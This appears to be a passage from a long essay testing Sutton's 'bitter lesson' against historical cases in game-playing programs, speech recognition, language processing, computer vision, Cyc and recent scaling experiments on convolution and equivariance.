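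Within a few years these programs had overtaken the hand-built ones on similar computers. Faster machines alone would not have been enough, because the obstacle had been partly a missing idea. Researchers soon added human knowledge to the new programs too, but now within a method that could make use of more computation. MoGo, another early program, used hand-written patterns for 3 × 3 areas of the board to make its random games more sensible, and it became considerably stronger.

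The best Go programs were still at the level of an advanced amateur when Ensmenger wrote in 2011. McCarthy had thought that a Go program would have to split the board into parts, as people do, and that nobody knew how to make a computer do this well. Nobody ever hand-coded a solution to that problem, and the programs that eventually beat the best players evaluated the whole board with a neural network.

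### Self-play and human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top Go professional, relied heavily on both computation and human knowledge. It added neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. One network suggested moves, and DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves in about 30 million positions from human games, then improved it by self-play. A second network estimated who would win. The networks' inputs included hand-designed features, such as whether a move would capture stones in a ladder, a chase that can run diagonally across the whole board. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in 2016.

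In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), DeepMind removed most of the human knowledge from AlphaGo. The new version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from games against itself. Its input was the positions of the stones, their recent history and whose turn it was, and it no longer evaluated positions by playing random games to the end. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games, which allows a fairly direct comparison of the two training methods.

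| Measure | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Strength at the start of training | Higher | Lower |
| Predicting professionals' moves | Better | Worse |
| Strength after 24 hours | Lower | Higher |

This follows the pattern Sutton describes, and the crossover came within a day. The network trained on human games had an early lead, but imitating people became a limitation once self-play had produced better moves than theirs. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had trained for several months and beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0, using 4 specialised processors against 48.

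The 100–0 score is weak evidence about the effect of human games in particular, because the two programs also had different networks and search methods. A later match against AlphaGo Master is more informative, because Master had essentially the same design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and used hand-made features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89–11. DeepMind did not give the two programs equal amounts of training, so some of that margin may come from computation.

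The one-day comparison is also limited because the network that learned from people had a fixed collection of games, while the other could generate new ones indefinitely. The experiment shows that a program does better if it can continue past human examples, but not that starting from them does lasting harm. Testing that would require two runs with the same total compute, both ending in self-play, with only one starting from human games. DeepMind reported that self-play needed only a few more hours of training than learning from experts did. The extra time mattered little to a company with its own processors, but the same computation would have taken a typical university group months.

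### How much compute Go knowledge saves

David Wu measured the value of some Go knowledge in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). His program, KataGo, learned by self-play like AlphaGo Zero, but with several improvements. Wu removed these one at a time, retrained KataGo in shortened runs, and estimated how much more compute it needed to reach the same strength.

| Part removed | Type | Compute needed without it |
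|---|---|---|
| Searching some self-play moves less thoroughly than others | General | 1.37 times |
| Forcing exploration, then removing its traces from the training targets | General | 1.25 times |
| Network layers that summarise the whole board | General | 1.60 times |
| Also predicting the opponent's reply | General | 1.30 times |
| Also predicting the final score and who will own each point | Go-specific | 1.65 times |
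| Go-specific inputs, such as ladders and groups that cannot die | Go-specific | 1.55 times |

If the effects are independent, the two Go-specific parts of KataGo together reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 2.6, and the four general parts reduce it by a factor of about 3.6. The distinction between Go-specific and general is not sharp, because many other tasks also have a final outcome that a designer could break into components for the network to predict. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of the AlphaZero method, after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. Wu estimated the total reduction in computation at about 50-fold, which includes the effect of other differences between the two systems.

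A factor of 2.6 is a modest advantage. A company whose compute grows fivefold a year would gain as much in about seven months, while a group on a fixed budget would have to wait more than two years for prices to fall far enough. But it was clearly worth having for Wu, who had far fewer resources than DeepMind. The knowledge was also unlikely to hold the program back later. KataGo's network can learn to ignore a ladder input that doesn't help, whereas a rule against moves into losing ladders would block them even in the rare cases when they are right.

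Wu's runs were too short to show whether the saving persists with much more training. If the network eventually learned to read ladders equally well by itself, the advantage would fade. But self-taught programs don't reliably discover everything that people know. In 2022 Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, even when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman. Its main trick was to let KataGo form a ring around some stones and then capture the ring. KataGo missed the danger, which a competent amateur would have noticed. A human player later learned the trick and used it to beat strong Go programs without a computer's help. Deep Blue in 1996 also had a weakness that an adaptable opponent could exploit, despite its great average strength.

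### What AlphaZero kept

AlphaZero extended AlphaGo Zero's approach to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) objected to DeepMind's description of these programs as starting from a blank slate. Besides the rules and the shape of the board, DeepMind's programmers, several of whom knew Go very well, had built in Monte Carlo tree search. They also used convolution, which suits Go because many patterns mean much the same wherever they occur on the board. AlphaGo Zero exploited the board's eight symmetries too, but the programmers left these out of the chess version because they knew the symmetries don't hold in chess.

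Marcus contrasted these programs with DeepMind's earlier Atari player, which had neither rules nor tree search built in. He guessed that DeepMind had tried that system on Go and failed, and concluded that the added structure explained much of AlphaGo's success. DeepMind's own figures support his conclusion about search. AlphaGo Zero's rating was about 5,200 with search and 3,100 when its network chose moves alone. If search counts as built-in knowledge, then building in knowledge worked for these programs.

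A defender of Sutton can reply that search and learning are the methods he recommends. Tree search assumes that the program can simulate the consequences of its actions and, in chess and Go, that two players with opposite aims take turns. These are assumptions about the task, but they hold for a huge number of games and don't include specific advice such as putting a rook on an open file. Sutton also allows for convolution in his essay.

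Later results strengthened this reply. AlphaZero did not use the symmetries of the board, even for Go, and won 60 of 100 games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, though it trained on much more hardware. In 2019 DeepMind introduced MuZero, which learned its own model of what follows each move instead of using the rules to simulate play. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and the same algorithm set a new record on the Atari games. Marcus had expected DeepMind to need more built-in machinery to handle both the board games and Atari. MuZero still contained tree search and convolution, so his objection to the phrase "blank slate" stands. But DeepMind had removed almost all the knowledge specific to any one game without reducing performance.

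These results don't answer Marcus's other warning, that success at Go would not carry over to every problem.

### The strongest chess engines

Volunteers built Leela Chess Zero on the same principles as AlphaZero. It became one of the two strongest chess programs, and its developers later replaced its convolutional network with a transformer. But in top tournaments since 2020, it has usually finished behind Stockfish, which AlphaZero had beaten in 2017.

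Stockfish caught up by adding a learned evaluation to its fast alpha-beta search. In 2020 its developers gave it a small neural network for evaluating positions, of a type Yu Nasu had invented for shogi programs. The network's inputs describe where each piece stands in relation to the king. Since a move changes only a few of these inputs, the program can update most of its calculation instead of starting again. That makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor to evaluate millions of positions a second. The design depends on knowing how chess moves work, but the network learns what makes a position good.

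Stockfish's hand-written evaluation helped train the networks that replaced it, because the first networks learned from scores the older program had produced by searching. Later networks also learned from Leela's games. By early 2024 the developers had deleted the hand-written evaluation, including the rules for pawn structure and king safety people had refined for years.

Stockfish still uses rules to guide its search. It spends less time on moves that look unpromising and more on critical lines, whereas Shannon's Type A program would search every move to the same depth. Stockfish has therefore moved a long way towards Type B. People propose most changes to these rules, and volunteers' computers then play thousands of games between the old and new versions. The developers keep a change only if the results show that it helps.

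## Speech, language, vision and the Cyc project

In speech, language and vision, someone has to decide what counts as progress, whereas a chess program can be judged by whether it wins. The choice of test affected which methods researchers used.

### DARPA's speech programme

In 1971 the defence agency DARPA began a five-year programme to build computers that could understand spoken sentences. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues list its targets in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (1980). A system had to understand connected speech, which has no pauses between words, from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words. It had to misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences and, on a very fast computer, take no more than a few times as long as the speech itself. The planners allowed an artificial grammar and a narrow task, such as searching a collection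 of documents, and still gave the project only a "moderate chance of success".

Speech is ambiguous at every level. A listener unsure of two words may have to choose among four phrases, including "tell Bob rings" and "till Bob brings". The teams wrote down what they knew about sounds, pronunciation, grammar and the task, and used it to narrow the choice. Their systems differed mainly in how they combined this knowledge.

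Hearsay-II, from Carnegie Mellon University, divided its knowledge of speech among independent programs. One proposed words that fitted the syllables, for example, and another predicted which words could come next. They posted their guesses to a shared data structure called a blackboard, and a scheduler selected which guess to pursue. HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, had similar parts, but its designers fixed in advance how those parts would call one another.

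Harpy, also from Carnegie Mellon, combined most of its knowledge into a single network before it processed any speech. A program turned the grammar into a network in which every path was a permitted sentence. It then replaced each word with a smaller network of its possible pronunciations and applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet. The finished network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compute. To recognise a sentence, Harpy looked for the path that best matched the sounds. It used beam search, which works through the sentence from left to right, keeps every path that scores close to the best one so far, and drops the rest.

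| System | Sentences misunderstood | Millions of instructions per second of speech | Average number of words the grammar allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5% | 28 | 33 |
| Hearsay-II | 9% or 26% | 85 | 33 or 46 |
| HWIM | 56% | 500 | 196 |
| System Development Corporation's entry | 76% | 92 | 105 |

Only Harpy clearly met the targets. The last two systems had much looser grammars, so their scores aren't comparable with Harpy's. Harpy can be compared fairly with Hearsay-II, because both used the same task, grammar, test sentences and first stage of sound processing.

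Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, thought Harpy won mainly for three reasons. It was efficient enough to keep unlikely paths for longer, so it seldom discarded the right one. It had better rules for the sounds between words. Each run also took little computation, so its developers had tested and tuned it far more. The first and third reasons come from efficient search, and the second from additional knowledge.

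Much of the accuracy also came from the grammar. Hearsay-II misunderstood 9% of sentences with the stricter grammar and 26% with the looser one. But a strict grammar also meant that Harpy could never recognise a sentence outside its network, however fast its computer. Hard constraints like this one cause performance to plateau.

### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model treats speech as the audible result of a sequence of hidden states, such as the beginning, middle and end of each sound. One set of probabilities describes how likely each state is to follow another, and a second describes the sounds that each state tends to produce. To recognise a recording, the program looks for the words W that maximise

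P(recording | W) × P(W).

The hidden Markov model supplies the first factor, and a language model supplies the second by estimating how common a sequence of words is. People choose and connect the hidden Markov model's states, but an algorithm estimates its probabilities from transcribed recordings, so the model improves with more data. Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* traces the method to government-sponsored cryptography research in the 1960s.

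James Baker used it in Dragon, a system that Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1974. Reddy, who led the university's speech research, compares Dragon with an earlier system, Hearsay-I, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong and Hearsay-I 69%, but Dragon was 5 to 10 times slower because it examined every path through its network. Bruce Lowerre then tested the design choices of both systems, according to the abstract of his 1976 thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*. The result was Harpy, which kept Dragon's network but left out the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

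Harpy, which won DARPA's speech recognition competition in the 1970s, ran on hand-written knowledge and used the least computation of the four systems. Sutton wrongly describes the competition as a win for statistical systems that did much more computation than the systems with human knowledge. Reddy also reports that speech was one of the few areas of AI where adding knowledge made a system faster as well as more accurate, which counts against Sutton's point that knowledge makes methods harder to scale. However, Harpy owed its network to a statistical system, and it succeeded through search, which Sutton recommends.

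Sutton's account fits the following decades much better. At IBM, a group under Frederick Jelinek had worked on statistical speech recognition since the early 1970s. The group was not part of DARPA's contest, and Erman and colleagues note that it aimed to rely very little on the narrow tasks and strict grammars that the contestants used. It built its language model by counting word sequences in large collections of text. By the mid-1980s it had a dictation system with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, although users had to pause between words. Jelinek famously remarked during this period, "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up."

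Hidden Markov models became the standard method in speech recognition during the 1980s, but the systems still used human knowledge. Most divided words into phonemes, looked up pronunciations in dictionaries that people had written, and measured sound on a frequency scale modelled on human hearing.

Neural networks replaced these parts gradually. From about 2010, researchers used them to score the sounds inside a hidden Markov model, which cut errors on telephone conversations by about a third. Later systems dropped the phonemes and the dictionary and learned to turn sound directly into text. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of recordings, but the model's input still used the frequency scale based on the ear. Speech recognition has therefore moved in the direction Sutton describes, but the shift took more than 40 years and did not quite eliminate built-in knowledge.

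### Measured evaluation and the end of hand-written rules

Research on written language went through a similar change, and its funding history suggests that short time horizons were not the main reason researchers built in knowledge. The senior researchers Gururaja and colleagues interviewed remembered a time of "patient money", when DARPA grants came without required deliverables. Researchers showed small demonstrations, which impressed people when a machine did something no machine had done before. Even with this freedom, much of the field wrote rules instead of pursuing general methods. Slow computers and a shortage of digital text may have left it little choice.

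Funding collapsed partly because of John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories who chaired a critical report on machine translation in 1966 and published a sceptical letter about speech recognition in 1969. Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, attributes the collapse to both. Pierce distrusted demonstrations and objected to pattern matching, the forerunner of today's statistical methods. He called it an artful deception that was "apt to succeed better and more quickly than science". He saw statistics as the tempting shortcut and understanding language as the long-term project, which is the reverse of the position in Sutton's essay.

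Charles Wayne of DARPA restarted the funding in the mid-1980s with programmes that emphasised evaluation. Church writes in *Emerging trends* (2017) that no other kind of programme could have won US funding at the time. In *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, Wayne names "objective performance evaluation" as one of the programmes' main features. In a typical evaluation, every team trained on the same data and took the same unseen test.

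Statistical methods did well on such tests because they handled common cases cheaply. A trigram model, for instance, predicts each word from the two before it:

P(next word | previous two words) = count of all three words together / count of the first two.

A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, fails on "The keys to the old cabinet are missing". After "old cabinet" it gives "is" a higher probability than "are", because "keys" is too far back to affect the prediction. A grammar can connect the verb to its subject. But most dependencies in ordinary text are short, so the trigram model scores well on tests that average over such text. Church reports that attempts to capture the unusual long dependencies tended to break more cases than they fixed.

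Church helped lead this change, and the reasons he gives for it are all short-term. The field had spent years on problems that were too hard, funding was scarce, and large collections of text had just become available, so he and his colleagues decided to "pick some low hanging fruit". Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that few papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but nearly all did a decade later. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, report that statistical papers went from rare to nearly universal at the field's main conferences over the same decade.

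One of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees blamed the shift from rules to statistical methods on Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and wanted measured results every year. Statistical methods had already displaced most rules by then, so Tether's policy can't have started the shift, though it may have made it harder to reverse. The earlier evaluations under Wayne are a more likely cause.

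In language research, pressure for measurable results worked against built-in knowledge, and so did the growth in available text. A collection of one million words had seemed large in the early 1980s, but by 1993 many laboratories had hundreds of millions. Human knowledge also returned in the form of labeled text. The Penn Treebank, released in 1993, was a large body of text in which linguists had marked the grammatical structure by hand. Statistical parsers, which work out a sentence's grammar, learned from those labels instead of from rules.

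### Church's warning

By 2011 Church thought the change had gone too far. He expected the easy gains to run out, and he worried that students were no longer learning what they would need next. Three leading textbooks did not mention Pierce, and only one discussed Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 criticism of simple neural networks. Students could become experts in statistical translation without hearing of basic results in linguistics.

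He had good technical reasons to expect trouble. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion possible three-word sequences and about 3 × 10²¹ five-word sequences. Nobody could collect enough text to count them, so a model of this type could not capture long dependencies just by getting bigger. The trigram model learned from data and needed very little knowledge of language, but it still plateaued.

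Another of Church's examples came from comments that AT&T's telephone operators had collected. Calling a company "Mickey Mouse" expressed a strong opinion, which was good for AT&T if the company was a competitor and bad if it was AT&T itself. The popular methods gave each word one weight and added up the weights, so they couldn't count "Mickey Mouse" as positive in one case and negative in the other. Minsky and Papert had identified this kind of limitation in 1969.

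Church suggested that the 2010s might see a return to linguistic theory. He expected translation systems to use richer and richer grammatical representations, and speech recognisers to need information about stress, which makes the "l" in "politics" sound different from the "l" in "political". The easy gains did run out, but neural networks replaced the trigrams. These networks can represent the Mickey Mouse case by combining words in an intermediate layer, and they learned long dependencies from text without anyone writing a grammar. In 2021, Church and Liberman acknowledged that the rebellion Church had predicted "took an unexpected turn".

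He was right that the field had dropped an idea it would need again. But that idea, neural networks, was a general method, and researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun had kept working on it while it was unfashionable. The yearly scores that had helped to remove hand-written rules may also have held back neural networks, as some of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees complained.

### Hand-designed features in vision

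Computer vision comes closest to the pattern in Sutton's essay. In 2005 Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), a way of describing part of an image so that a program could tell whether it showed a pedestrian. It has four steps:

1. At each pixel, measure how sharply the brightness changes and in which direction.
2. Divide a window of 64 × 128 pixels into cells of 8 × 8, and add up the strength of the edges in each cell for nine directions.
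3. Group the cells into overlapping blocks of 2 × 2, and rescale each block so that strong or weak lighting makes little difference.
4. Give the resulting 3,780 numbers to a simple classifier, which learns a weight for each one from labelled examples.

The first three steps build in the knowledge that a person's outline matters more than the colour of their clothes, and that a small shift in an arm shouldn't change the answer. On a difficult new set of photographs, HOG produced at least ten times fewer false alarms than the best earlier features at the same detection rate. But Dalal and Triggs found that smoothing the image before measuring the edges, a routine step at the time, made detection worse.

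SIFT, an earlier feature by David Lowe, builds similar histograms around distinctive points in an image. Such features dominated the first years of the ImageNet competition, which began in 2010. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and a program got an image wrong if the right category wasn't among its five best guesses. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011.

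In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3%, while the runner-up, which used hand-designed features, had 26.2%. Their neural network, AlexNet, had 60 million parameters and learned its own features from the pixels. The winning entry was trained with some extra images, but a version trained without them still reached 16.4%. The best result from hand-designed features had not improved since the year before. Two years of results are too few to show that these features had reached their limit, and most of the field switched to neural networks soon afterwards, so nobody found out how much more they could have improved.

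AlexNet trained in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games, so it did not need a huge budget. Networks of the same general type had been reading handwritten digits on bank cheques since the 1990s, so the crossover came much earlier for digits than for photographs. Church and Liberman quote LeCun's explanation for the delay: when hardware is slow and software is hard to obtain, "people will find ways to dismiss good ideas". They add that shared benchmarks later helped neural networks, because sceptics could check the results.

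Some of the older ideas survived, although Sutton writes that the field has discarded them. The first layer of AlexNet learned to detect edges in different directions, much as HOG does. Dalal and Triggs had therefore chosen a sensible first step, and the weakness of their design was that the later features were fixed too. AlexNet's designers also built in knowledge, by using convolution and by training the network on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs, since a mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog. SIFT remained in use for other tasks, such as reconstructing a three-dimensional scene from photographs.

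### Cyc

Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium of American technology companies. Short deadlines can't explain the project. *CYC*, an early paper by Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), argued that machine learning and language understanding had failed to scale up because programs in both fields lacked knowledge of the real world.

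Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) gave the full argument in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. Feigenbaum had helped build Dendral, a program that works out the structure of molecules. One chemical formula had 42,867,912 conceivable structures. Each source of chemical knowledge ruled some out, until only one remained. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that a researcher could either wait decades for a computer 43 million times as powerful or ask chemists what they know. Their general claim, which they called the Knowledge Principle, was that a program performs a complex task well mainly because of its specific knowledge of that task.

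Programs like Dendral failed on problems outside their speciality. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might conclude that a rusty car had measles. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that to avoid such mistakes, a system needed the everyday facts that people never bother to state, such as that water flows downhill.

They wanted a computer to learn these facts eventually, but believed it couldn't start that way. Lenat's earlier program Eurisko had run for thousands of hours, making discoveries from a small stock of concepts, until it stopped finding new ones. He had expected computing time to be the limit, but concluded that the limit was how little the program knew at the start. So their plan for the next three decades was to write a large body of knowledge by hand, then let the system add to it by reading, and finally let it do research. They estimated that the first stage would take a decade,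 $50 million and about 200 person-years.

Lenat and Feigenbaum had also considered relying on computation, as Sutton later recommended. They argued that the work in many search problems grows exponentially, so a faster computer gains only a few more steps, whereas knowledge can slow the growth. But they thought enough speed might suffice for tasks with a fixed standard, such as beating every human at chess or understanding spoken words in real time. Sutton later used chess and speech as two of his four cases. Lenat and Feigenbaum scorned learning from scratch, and listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the vain hopes of colleagues who wanted an elegant solution.

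By 1995 the project had used about 100 person-years of work, according to *CYC* (Lenat, 1995). Its staff had entered roughly a million statements by hand, covering about 100,000 concepts. The work continued at a company, Cycorp, and eventually passed 1,000 person-years, at least five times the original estimate. Cycorp found customers in government and business, but Cyc's reading never replaced most of the hand-coding. Lenat was still working on Cyc when he died in 2023.

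Language models learned from text without a hand-written store of common sense, and they can now easily interpret the sentences that Lenat and Feigenbaum chose as hard cases, such as "The box is in the pen" and "The ink is in the pen". The claim that hand-coding had to come before learning from text was therefore wrong as a general rule, though it may have been right in 1987, when no computer was powerful enough to train such a model.

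Cyc is good evidence about why researchers build in human knowledge. Its founders had a reasoned belief about what intelligence needs, and they planned for 30 years of work. They mocked others' taste for elegant theories and chose decades of tedious data entry, so such a taste doesn't explain their approach. The project also doesn't fit Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, because its founders expected most of the benefit to come later.

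Cyc is weaker evidence about the long run. Cycorp kept much of its system private and published few results on shared tests, so outsiders could not easily tell how well it worked. Cyc also had far fewer resources than its eventual competitors. The $50 million in the original estimate is about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every half day in the third quarter of 2026.

### The limits of case histories

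People choose historical examples after they know which approach won. Someone collecting cases in 1980 could have drawn the opposite lesson from Sutton's. Erman and colleagues described how the first AI programs relied on general methods, most famously Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, and were then outperformed by programs full of expert knowledge, such as Dendral. Few people now retell that story as a defeat for general methods, and Church's survey of textbooks suggests how quickly researchers forget the losing side's arguments. General methods that failed and were never revived are even less likely to be cited as examples.

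The causes are also hard to separate because so much changed at once. Between Harpy and the dictation systems of the 1990s, speech researchers gained faster computers, far more recordings, better algorithms and a new way of winning grants. AlexNet's designers had a large set of labelled photographs and programmable graphics cards, neither of which Dalal and Triggs had in 2005. If labels made for a task count as built-in knowledge, ImageNet also supplied a great deal of it, although every entrant received the same labels.

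Comparisons between older and newer methods occasionally hold the training data constant. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft trained a neural network and an older statistical model on the same 309 hours of telephone conversations. The older model got 27.4% of the words wrong and the network 18.5%, a difference that more data can't explain. A system of the older type needed about 2,000 hours of recordings to reach a similar error rate. But the network also took much more computation to train, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra computation from that of the design.

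## Experiments that add or remove built-in knowledge

The comparison at Microsoft measured the gap between two speech systems at a single scale. To find a crossover, researchers have to train both kinds of system on the same task several times, with more data or compute each time, and see whether the gap closes. A few groups have done this since 2020 with photographs, colliding objects and molecules. They mostly tested knowledge of geometry, built into the structure of a neural network.

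Such an experiment can end in a crossover, in a lasting head start for the system with more built-in knowledge, or in a tie.

### Convolution and equivariance

Suppose a row of six pixels has the brightness values 0, 0, 9, 9, 0, 0. A simple convolutional filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, which gives 0, 9, 0, −9, 0. The 9 marks the left edge of the bright patch and the −9 marks the right edge. If the patch moves one pixel to the right, the edges in the output move with it, giving 0, 0, 9, 0, −9. The filter needs only two parameters because it uses the same ones at every position. A layer that connected all six pixels to all five outputs would need 30, and it would have to learn to detect edges separately at each position.

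An operation f is equivariant to a change g if applying g to the input changes the output in a matching way, so that f(g·x) = g·f(x). Convolution is equivariant to shifts. It also builds in locality, the assumption that a pixel's neighbours matter most, because each filter covers only a small area.

For molecules, the important change is rotation. Suppose one atom pulls another to the right with a force of (2, 0). If the molecule turns 90 degrees anticlockwise, the force must become (0, 2), while the molecule's energy stays the same. In an equivariant network, the predicted forces turn with the molecule at every angle, even before training. An unconstrained network has to learn this, usually by training on randomly rotated copies of the molecules (data augmentation).

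Data augmentation also builds in human knowledge, because researchers who add rotated examples must already know that rotation leaves the physics unchanged. Many of these experiments therefore compare building the same knowledge into the network's structure with putting it in the training data.

### Images

The Vision Transformer drops most of the assumptions built into convolution. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into square patches and fed them to a standard Transformer as if they were words. In every layer, each patch can draw information from every other patch. The network has no built-in information about which patches are neighbours, apart from the cutting itself and an adjustment for images of a different size.

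"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" compared the Vision Transformer with ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks. The researchers trained both on collections of 1.3 million, 14 million and 303 million labelled photographs, then fine-tuned them and measured their accuracy on ImageNet. With the smallest collection, the Vision Transformers were a few percentage points behind ResNets of similar size. With the largest, the best Vision Transformer reached 88.55%, compared with 87.54% for the best ResNet, while using about a quarter of the compute.

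A second experiment narrowed down the crossover point by training models on random subsets of the largest dataset, with the same settings throughout. A small Vision Transformer did much worse than a ResNet that took similar compute to run when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more. The same happened with a larger pair of models.

This looks very much like Sutton's pattern, and the Vision Transformer also learned some of the knowledge its designers had left out. It learned similar position codes for patches that were close together, and parts of its early layers attended mostly to nearby patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also built hybrids, which processed the image with convolution before passing the result to a Transformer. The hybrids did slightly better than pure Transformers on small compute budgets, but the advantage disappeared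 on larger ones.

But the crossover may have depended on the choice of convolutional network. Both sides had the same optimiser and similar training settings, but the ResNet design dated from 2015 and had received only a few updates. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) points out that earlier comparisons had mixed up the effects of architecture and newer training procedures. It modernises a convolutional network step by step, borrowing design choices from Transformers but keeping the convolutions. The resulting network was competitive with Transformers in accuracy and scalability.

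Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, trained purely convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images, more than ten times as many as in the 2020 experiment. Training runs used from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. Accuracy on ImageNet rose steadily with compute and reached 90.4%. This matched Vision Transformers trained on 3 billion similar images, which had scored between 90.2% and 90.45% using an estimated 120,000 to 280,000 core-hours.

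Smith and colleagues took the Transformers' scores from other papers, so each type of network was tuned by its own developers. They compared the two only at the top of the range, and their networks suit TPU-v4 chips better than other hardware. A real difference could also be hard to detect at scores around 90%, because some of ImageNet's labels are wrong. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that convolution limits performance to a level that Transformers can exceed.

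They conclude that their work reinforces the bitter lesson, because compute and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. But Sutton also predicts that the design with more built-in knowledge will fall behind, and here it did not. Combining the two designs may even have been slightly better than using either alone. *CoAtNet* (2021) describes networks that use both convolution and attention. One matched the best Vision Transformer's score of 90.45% with 1.5 times less computation, and the highest-scoring one reached 90.88%.

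Removing still more knowledge has so far meant much lower accuracy. *Scaling MLPs* (2023) tests plain networks that connect every pixel to every unit in the next layer. These networks would learn just as well if the pixels of all the images were scrambled in the same way, so they have no built-in knowledge of how images are structured. They improved greatly with scale, and the paper concludes that enough scale can make up for a poor inductive bias. But their best accuracy was only about 58% on a cleaned-up version of ImageNet's labels, compared with 90.72% for the best Vision Transformer of 2020. The plain networks had less training data, so the gap might narrow further, but nobody has yet found a scale at which they catch up. Extra compute helped these networks most when more of it went to additional examples, which fits the idea that built-in knowledge substitutes for data.

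### Colliding objects

Rotation is a cleaner test than convolution, because the laws of physics are the same in every direction. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one on 400,000 simulated sequences of rigid objects falling and colliding. Each network was given a scene at two moments and had to predict where everything would be at the next. The training computation ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

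The prediction error followed a power law in both cases, where C is now the number of operations:

- ordinary transformer: 1.03 × C^−0.268
- equivariant transformer: 0.14 × C^−0.236

By these formulas, the ordinary transformer's error was 2.3 times the equivariant network's at the smallest budget and 1.8 times at the largest. The transformer needs about 13 times as much compute to halve its error, so this is a much larger advantage in compute than Go knowledge gave in KataGo's ablations. If the formulas held at larger budgets, the two networks would have equal error at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred million times the largest budget in the experiment. But the difference between the exponents is well within the margin of error, so the results are also consistent with the transformer never catching up.

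Comparing the networks by operation count favors the equivariant one, because its code used the hardware less efficiently. Two networks with the same count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten, which would cancel most of the equivariant network's advantage. Better software might fix that. Brehmer and colleagues tuned both networks by hand and repeated the small-budget runs with higher learning rates, so the tuning seems reasonably fair.

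The ordinary transformer also had built-in knowledge. In both networks, the input order of a scene's parts made no difference, half of the attention stayed within a single object, and each object moved as a rigid whole. Enforcing rigidity had substantially improved accuracy in early tests. The experiment therefore measures the value of adding one more piece of knowledge to a system that already had several.

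### Forces between atoms

Chemists can calculate the forces between atoms from quantum mechanics, but the calculation is slow, so they train networks to approximate it. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four network designs on up to 34 million molecules, using each molecule once. As compute C increased, the combined error in energies and forces fell as C^−0.14 for an unconstrained network and as C^−0.40 for eSEN, the most elaborate equivariant one. Two designs with an intermediate amount of built-in geometry had exponents of −0.17 and −0.26. *The Illusion of Replacement* cites these measurements.

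The advantage of building in symmetry grew with scale. According to the fitted curves, the unconstrained network's error was 1.3 times eSEN's at 10¹⁵ operations and 4.4 times eSEN's at 10¹⁷. The gap also widened when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh counted hours of training time instead of operations, so inefficient code does not explain it.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka's proof gives one reason to expect a steeper curve, since a continuous symmetry reduces the number of dimensions a learner must handle. But rotation removes only three dimensions, and a molecule with 30 atoms has 90. As Ngo and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge, that reduction looks far too small to explain such a large change.

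Part of the explanation may be that eSEN was compared with a weak unconstrained network. The researchers tried 12 combinations of settings for that network and used published settings for eSEN, so eSEN had no obvious advantage in tuning. But they chose a basic design for the unconstrained network after ordinary transformers proved unstable. The designs also differed in more than symmetry, and every model had to fit on a single graphics card.

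Other groups have since got much better results without built-in symmetry. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave a plain transformer only the atoms' types and coordinates, plus overall properties such as charge. They trained it to predict first a coarse version of each energy and force, then the exact values. With a billion parameters, and the same training data and compute as eSEN, it was competitive with eSEN on some measures of accuracy. It also learned to attend less to distant atoms, with attention dropping off at 6 to 12 ångströms, about the cutoff that designers of specialised networks choose by hand.

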